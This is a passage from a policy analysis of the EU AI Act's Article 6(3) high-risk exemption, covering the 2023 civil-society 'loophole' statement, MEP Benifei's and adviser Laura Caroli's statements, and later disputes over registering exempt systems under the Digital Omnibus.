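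The database is unlikely to hold many of these entries soon. The Digital Omnibus postponed the classification rules to December 2027 but did not mention the section containing the registration duty, so that duty has formally applied since August 2026. However, the duty arises only when a provider concludes under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk, and providers have little reason to do that before Article 6 applies.

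## The loophole criticism and Benifei's defence

### The statement of September 2023

On 7 September 2023, less than a month before the presidency took its compromise on Article 6 to Parliament, 118 organisations published a joint statement against the exemption. According to Statewatch's *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated the statement. The signatories ranged from Amnesty International and the European consumer organisation BEUC to the Swedish Asthma and Allergy Association. AlgorithmWatch also signed, although it had not complained about Article 6 in its first reaction to the co-rapporteurs' draft. It published the text as *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023).

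The signatories wanted to restore the Commission's 2021 rule, under which every listed system was high-risk. Their main objection, in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), was that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. That was a fair description of the Council's text but less so of Parliament's, which required notice to a national authority, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote.

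The signatories rejected both versions and did not ask for Parliament's procedure as a fallback. In hindsight this looks like a tactical mistake, because the negotiators later dropped the notification and kept the self-assessment. Still, asking for Parliament's procedure might not have saved the notification.

They also blamed the change on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players", but cited no evidence. The identical wording in Hahn's and Maydell's 2022 amendments hints at a shared draft, but that wording was about human oversight, not Article 6.

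More than 60 organisations made a similar demand in a second open letter that month. According to Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*, they wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment for all high-risk systems and a guarantee that developers could not exempt themselves. The two demands are linked because a system removed from the high-risk class would not need the impact assessment.

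### The objections and the enacted law

The simplest argument against self-assessment is that companies "have profit incentives to understate the risks", as EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) puts it. The enacted law leaves that incentive in place, because exempting a CV sorter is still much cheaper than complying, and no authority has to approve the exemption before the sale.

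The Act does limit what a company can plausibly claim. The signatories gave four examples of high-risk uses: monitoring students, assessing creditworthiness, evaluating job-seekers and determining who gets welfare benefits. Software that does any of these things will usually evaluate individuals from their personal data, which counts as profiling and rules out an exemption. The profiling rule covers most of the cases the signatories had in mind, although the provider still judges for itself whether its system profiles anyone. The presidency put that rule in writing less than three weeks after the statement, but did not cite the statement as the reason in its note.

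The signatories also predicted "high legal uncertainty" over which systems were high-risk. The legislators partly met this objection. The two texts under discussion in September 2023 relied on the phrases "purely accessory" and "significant risk", whereas the Act now has four conditions, which the Commission's draft guidelines apply to concrete products. But the guidance came late, and *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that it covers only classification. In May 2026 a company could therefore get some idea of whether its product was high-risk, but was still waiting for the Commission's guidance on the duties that would follow.

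Classifying a system under Article 6 is difficult even for a company acting in good faith. Bertolini et al. compare it to the riddle of the Sphinx. The developer has to ask whether the system is on the Annex III list, whether it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, whether the exemption covers it, whether it profiles people and whether its provider has declared it exempt. Under the Commission's proposed 2021 rule, the first two questions would have been enough.

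Another fear was that member states would split the single market by interpreting "high-risk" differently. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines, which should help. But the guidelines won't settle every borderline case, and two authorities could disagree about the same shortlisting tool until the Court of Justice rules on such a case.

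The signatories doubted that authorities would have the resources to monitor all these self-assessments. Laura Caroli, Benifei's policy adviser and lead technical negotiator on the Act, had a partial answer in April 2024. In *Will the EU AI Act work?*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she compared the Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, cases pile up in Ireland, where most non-EU technology companies have their European base. Under the AI Act, the authority steps in wherever the product is in circulation, so the work is spread more evenly. Caroli did not mention that several authorities may each have to judge the same CV tool, which makes conflicting interpretations more likely.

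Caroli worried that the authorities' staff would lack the skills to assess AI, and by November 2025 she was also less confident about their resources. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) read the Commission's wish to take over more of the enforcement as a possible sign that member states knew they could not supervise everything. Benifei's warning in 2026 that only eight states had named their central contact authority also suggests they could not. So the objection about resources looks well founded. Dropping Parliament's notification procedure reduced the authorities' workload, but only by having them check less.

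The last argument in the statement was that unscrupulous developers would avoid the rules and put responsible ones at a disadvantage. The Act now provides fines for deliberate misclassification and a public register where companies can look up their competitors' claims. Both are useful against a competitor that registers, but one that ignores the procedure is harder to find.

Caroli described another loophole, outside Article 6(3). The duties depend on the system's intended purpose, and she thought it would be "very easy" for providers to claim a purpose that is not on the list. A company could sell its CV sorter as a general tool for ranking documents, and would then need neither a written assessment nor a register entry. This weakens the signatories' case for the 2021 rule, which they saw as the "objective" alternative, because that rule also relied on the provider's description of its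 own product. Restoring it would have stopped providers from deciding whether a listed system was exempt, but they could still have claimed that their system was not on the list.

After the Act passed, the campaigners turned to defending one of the exemption's safeguards, the registration of exempt systems. When the Commission proposed to end it, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals signed a letter against the proposal, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus*. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi explained that registration matters because Article 6(3) already gives providers discretion over classification. After Parliament and the Council agreed to keep the duty, EDRi (2026) said that this stopped one major rollback, but complained that the legislators had still weakened transparency and should not have reopened the Act.

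### Complaints from scholars and from industry

Some legal scholars, including Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, think the problem goes well beyond Article 6. Both worked with the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics from 2018, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator. In *The European Union’s AI Act*, they argue that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers "without adequate oversight or effective mechanisms for redress". They describe the Council's self-assessment as further diluting protection that was already limited. They also criticise the Commission's original proposal for letting providers check their own compliance, so a return to the 2021 rule would not have satisfied them.

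They slightly simplify the history when they write that Parliament "retained the Council's proposal" to let providers assess themselves. Hahn had tabled a similar test in Parliament before the Council adopted its position, and Parliament added the notification procedure.

The final Act gives people better redress than the 2021 proposal did. Caroli points to a new right to a meaningful explanation of a decision made by an AI system, and Agence Europe reported in December 2023 that individuals would be able to complain to a market surveillance authority. But the right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. A job applicant rejected by an employer that used a wrongly exempted tool would first have to persuade an authority that the tool was high-risk, probably without knowing much about how it worked.

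Industry has complained that the high-risk rules are too broad and too hard to apply, but many of these complaints concern regulated products, which the exemption does not cover. In *AI Act Simplification* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom calls for moving the high-risk requirements for such products into the laws on each sector. The Digital Omnibus nearly failed over the same demand. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), Parliament's mandate would have taken all the regulated product sectors out of the Act, and industry's push for this was "relentless". The negotiators eventually took out only one of the twelve sectors, machinery.

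One industry demand concerning the Annex III list was to end the registration of exempt systems. KIBV (2026), the position paper of a German association of AI companies, welcomes the Commission's proposal to do so and says the association had advocated it. Caroli was unconvinced, and said she would love to hear from industry why it was so complicated to fill in a registration form with only nine items of basic information.

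The complaint that the law is hard to apply has better support. Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed people at affected organisations for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), and report that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to a particular use. But the difficulty they describe comes largely from the overlap between the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, so a clearer exemption would help these firms only a little.

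Civil society and industry therefore agree that classification is uncertain, but they want opposite remedies. The automatic rule would let a small software company quickly determine whether its product is high-risk, but the company would face high compliance costs if a harmless product were on the list.

### Benifei's own words, 2023 to 2025

Benifei spoke most directly about the exemption in June 2023, before the signatories published their statement. In May, speaking about the compromise text as a whole, he had told Agence Europe that he expected few changes because "we have strong support with this compromise". That text already contained the significant-risk test.

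On 17 June, three days after the plenary vote, Benifei explained in euradio's *Plénière au Parlement* (2023) how Parliament had decided what counted as high-risk. He said it had picked areas where the values at stake were high, such as health and work. Developers with a system in one of these areas would consider whether it posed a significant risk. If they thought it did not, they could "ask for an exception" and take the matter to the national authorities. All other systems in these areas would need a conformity assessment.

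Benifei's answer of June 2023 is the closest he comes to defending the exemption, and it relies on the authorities being involved. He made the procedure sound stricter than it was even in Parliament's text, which required a provider to notify the authorities but let it start selling without waiting for an answer. After the October trilogue, his description no longer fitted the law at all, since a provider now does not ask anybody for an exception. His answer therefore cannot serve as a defence of the enacted Article 6(3), and it does not show what he thought about dropping the step he had described.

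Benifei also wrote about the test that year in *Tightening the guardrails for AI*, an article in the *Progressive Post*, a magazine of the European centre-left. He presented the test as a change from the Commission's proposal: listed systems "must now also pose a 'significant risk'" of harm. He warned that applying it "will be delicate", because it would mean assessing the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the harm, but he did not say who would assess them.

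He supported the text, but his published worry resembles the signatories' complaint about legal uncertainty. If the final guidelines follow the Commission's draft, however, providers will not do this weighing, and most of the difficulty will be in interpreting words like "narrow" and "preparatory".

Elsewhere in the article, Benifei credits the Socialists and Democrats with a good compromise on video surveillance and calls the fundamental rights impact assessment "very important for our political group". He doesn't praise the significant-risk test in this way, but that is weak evidence that he was lukewarm about it, because he was summarising a long law in a short article. He also says that members of the same political group often pursued very different positions, which made the negotiations hard.

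When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, Benifei said it would put rights and freedoms at the heart of AI's development and that implementation would be essential. Agence Europe's report of the deal mentioned exemptions for suppliers who "can prove" that their system poses no significant risk, but the agreed text did not require suppliers to prove this to anyone before selling the system.

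In March 2024 Benifei told Baccini (*Benifei*, 2024) that the Act contained important rules for workers, including the classification of workplace AI as high-risk. He added that "these are all things that were not in the original text". If he meant to include the classification, he was mistaken. The Commission had put employment on the high-risk list in 2021, with no exemption, and the later negotiations made that classification conditional. He may have meant only the ban on emotion recognition and the duty to inform workers, both of which he mentioned in the same answer.

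That spring, Benifei explicitly defended self-assessment in an interview with the consultancy Publyon. He said the legislators had chosen it to "not put too many bureaucratic burdens on businesses", which they expected to act responsibly. He was talking about the conformity assessment of systems already classed as high-risk, so his remarks were not an answer to the loophole criticism. A person can consistently trust companies to carry out that assessment and still want an official to review any claim that the requirements don't apply.

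Benifei's longest retrospective is *La costruzione dell’AI Act* (2025), an Italian article in a law journal. In it, he recalls listening to people whom opaque welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged as fraudsters, and to workers whom automated selection had shut out. He says he had to hold together a broad majority in which some groups wanted simpler rules and growth while others wanted bans and strong protections. He writes that they converged on legal clarity and proportionality. He lists simplified duties for small firms, guidance for start-ups and supervised testing schemes as measures to help innovation.

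Benifei does not mention the exemption in the article. Proportionality would be an obvious argument for it, while the obvious argument against it would be legal clarity, since the Commission's rule was clearer. He praises both principles in general but makes neither argument, so his praise does not show how he would balance them in Article 6.

Benifei does not discuss the exemption in his other interviews either. In *Meet the Europeans behind the world’s first AI regulation* (Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali, 2024), Tudorache rather than Benifei talks about the high-risk list, and he stresses that new uses can always be added. On a later podcast summarised by Mukherjee, Benifei argued that people would not accept AI in areas such as hiring unless they trusted it, and called for adequate resources for the bodies that enforce the Act. He does not respond in any of these interviews or articles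 to the charge that companies can exempt themselves.

These public statements show which reasons Benifei was willing to give and emphasise, but not whether those reasons decided the outcome. He was promoting a law he had helped to write, and he had to speak for a majority that included members who, judging by his first draft, had wanted the exemption more than he did. His silence after October 2023 is even harder to interpret. He may have regretted the concession, considered the matter minor, or never been asked about it.

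### Caroli on the registration duty

Web and news searches found no public comment from Benifei on the Commission's 2025 proposal to end registration. The rapporteurs for the Digital Omnibus were Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari, not Benifei. Caroli commented on the day the Commission published the proposal, but by then she was writing under her own name on her own blog, so her views are not evidence of his.

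Caroli said registration was meant to ensure "a minimum level of traceability" and prevent abuse. Without it, she said, there would be "one less safeguard" against companies that wanted to get round the Act unnoticed. She thus agreed with the campaigners that some providers would misuse the exemption if nobody could trace them, but she defended the system they had opposed, which combined self-assessment with a register.

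She also rejected the Commission's description of its amendments as technical, writing that some of the provisions it wanted to reopen had been the object of "a very delicate political negotiation". She expected a backlash over registration in particular, since even Renew Europe, the liberal group, had raised it in a letter to the Commission.
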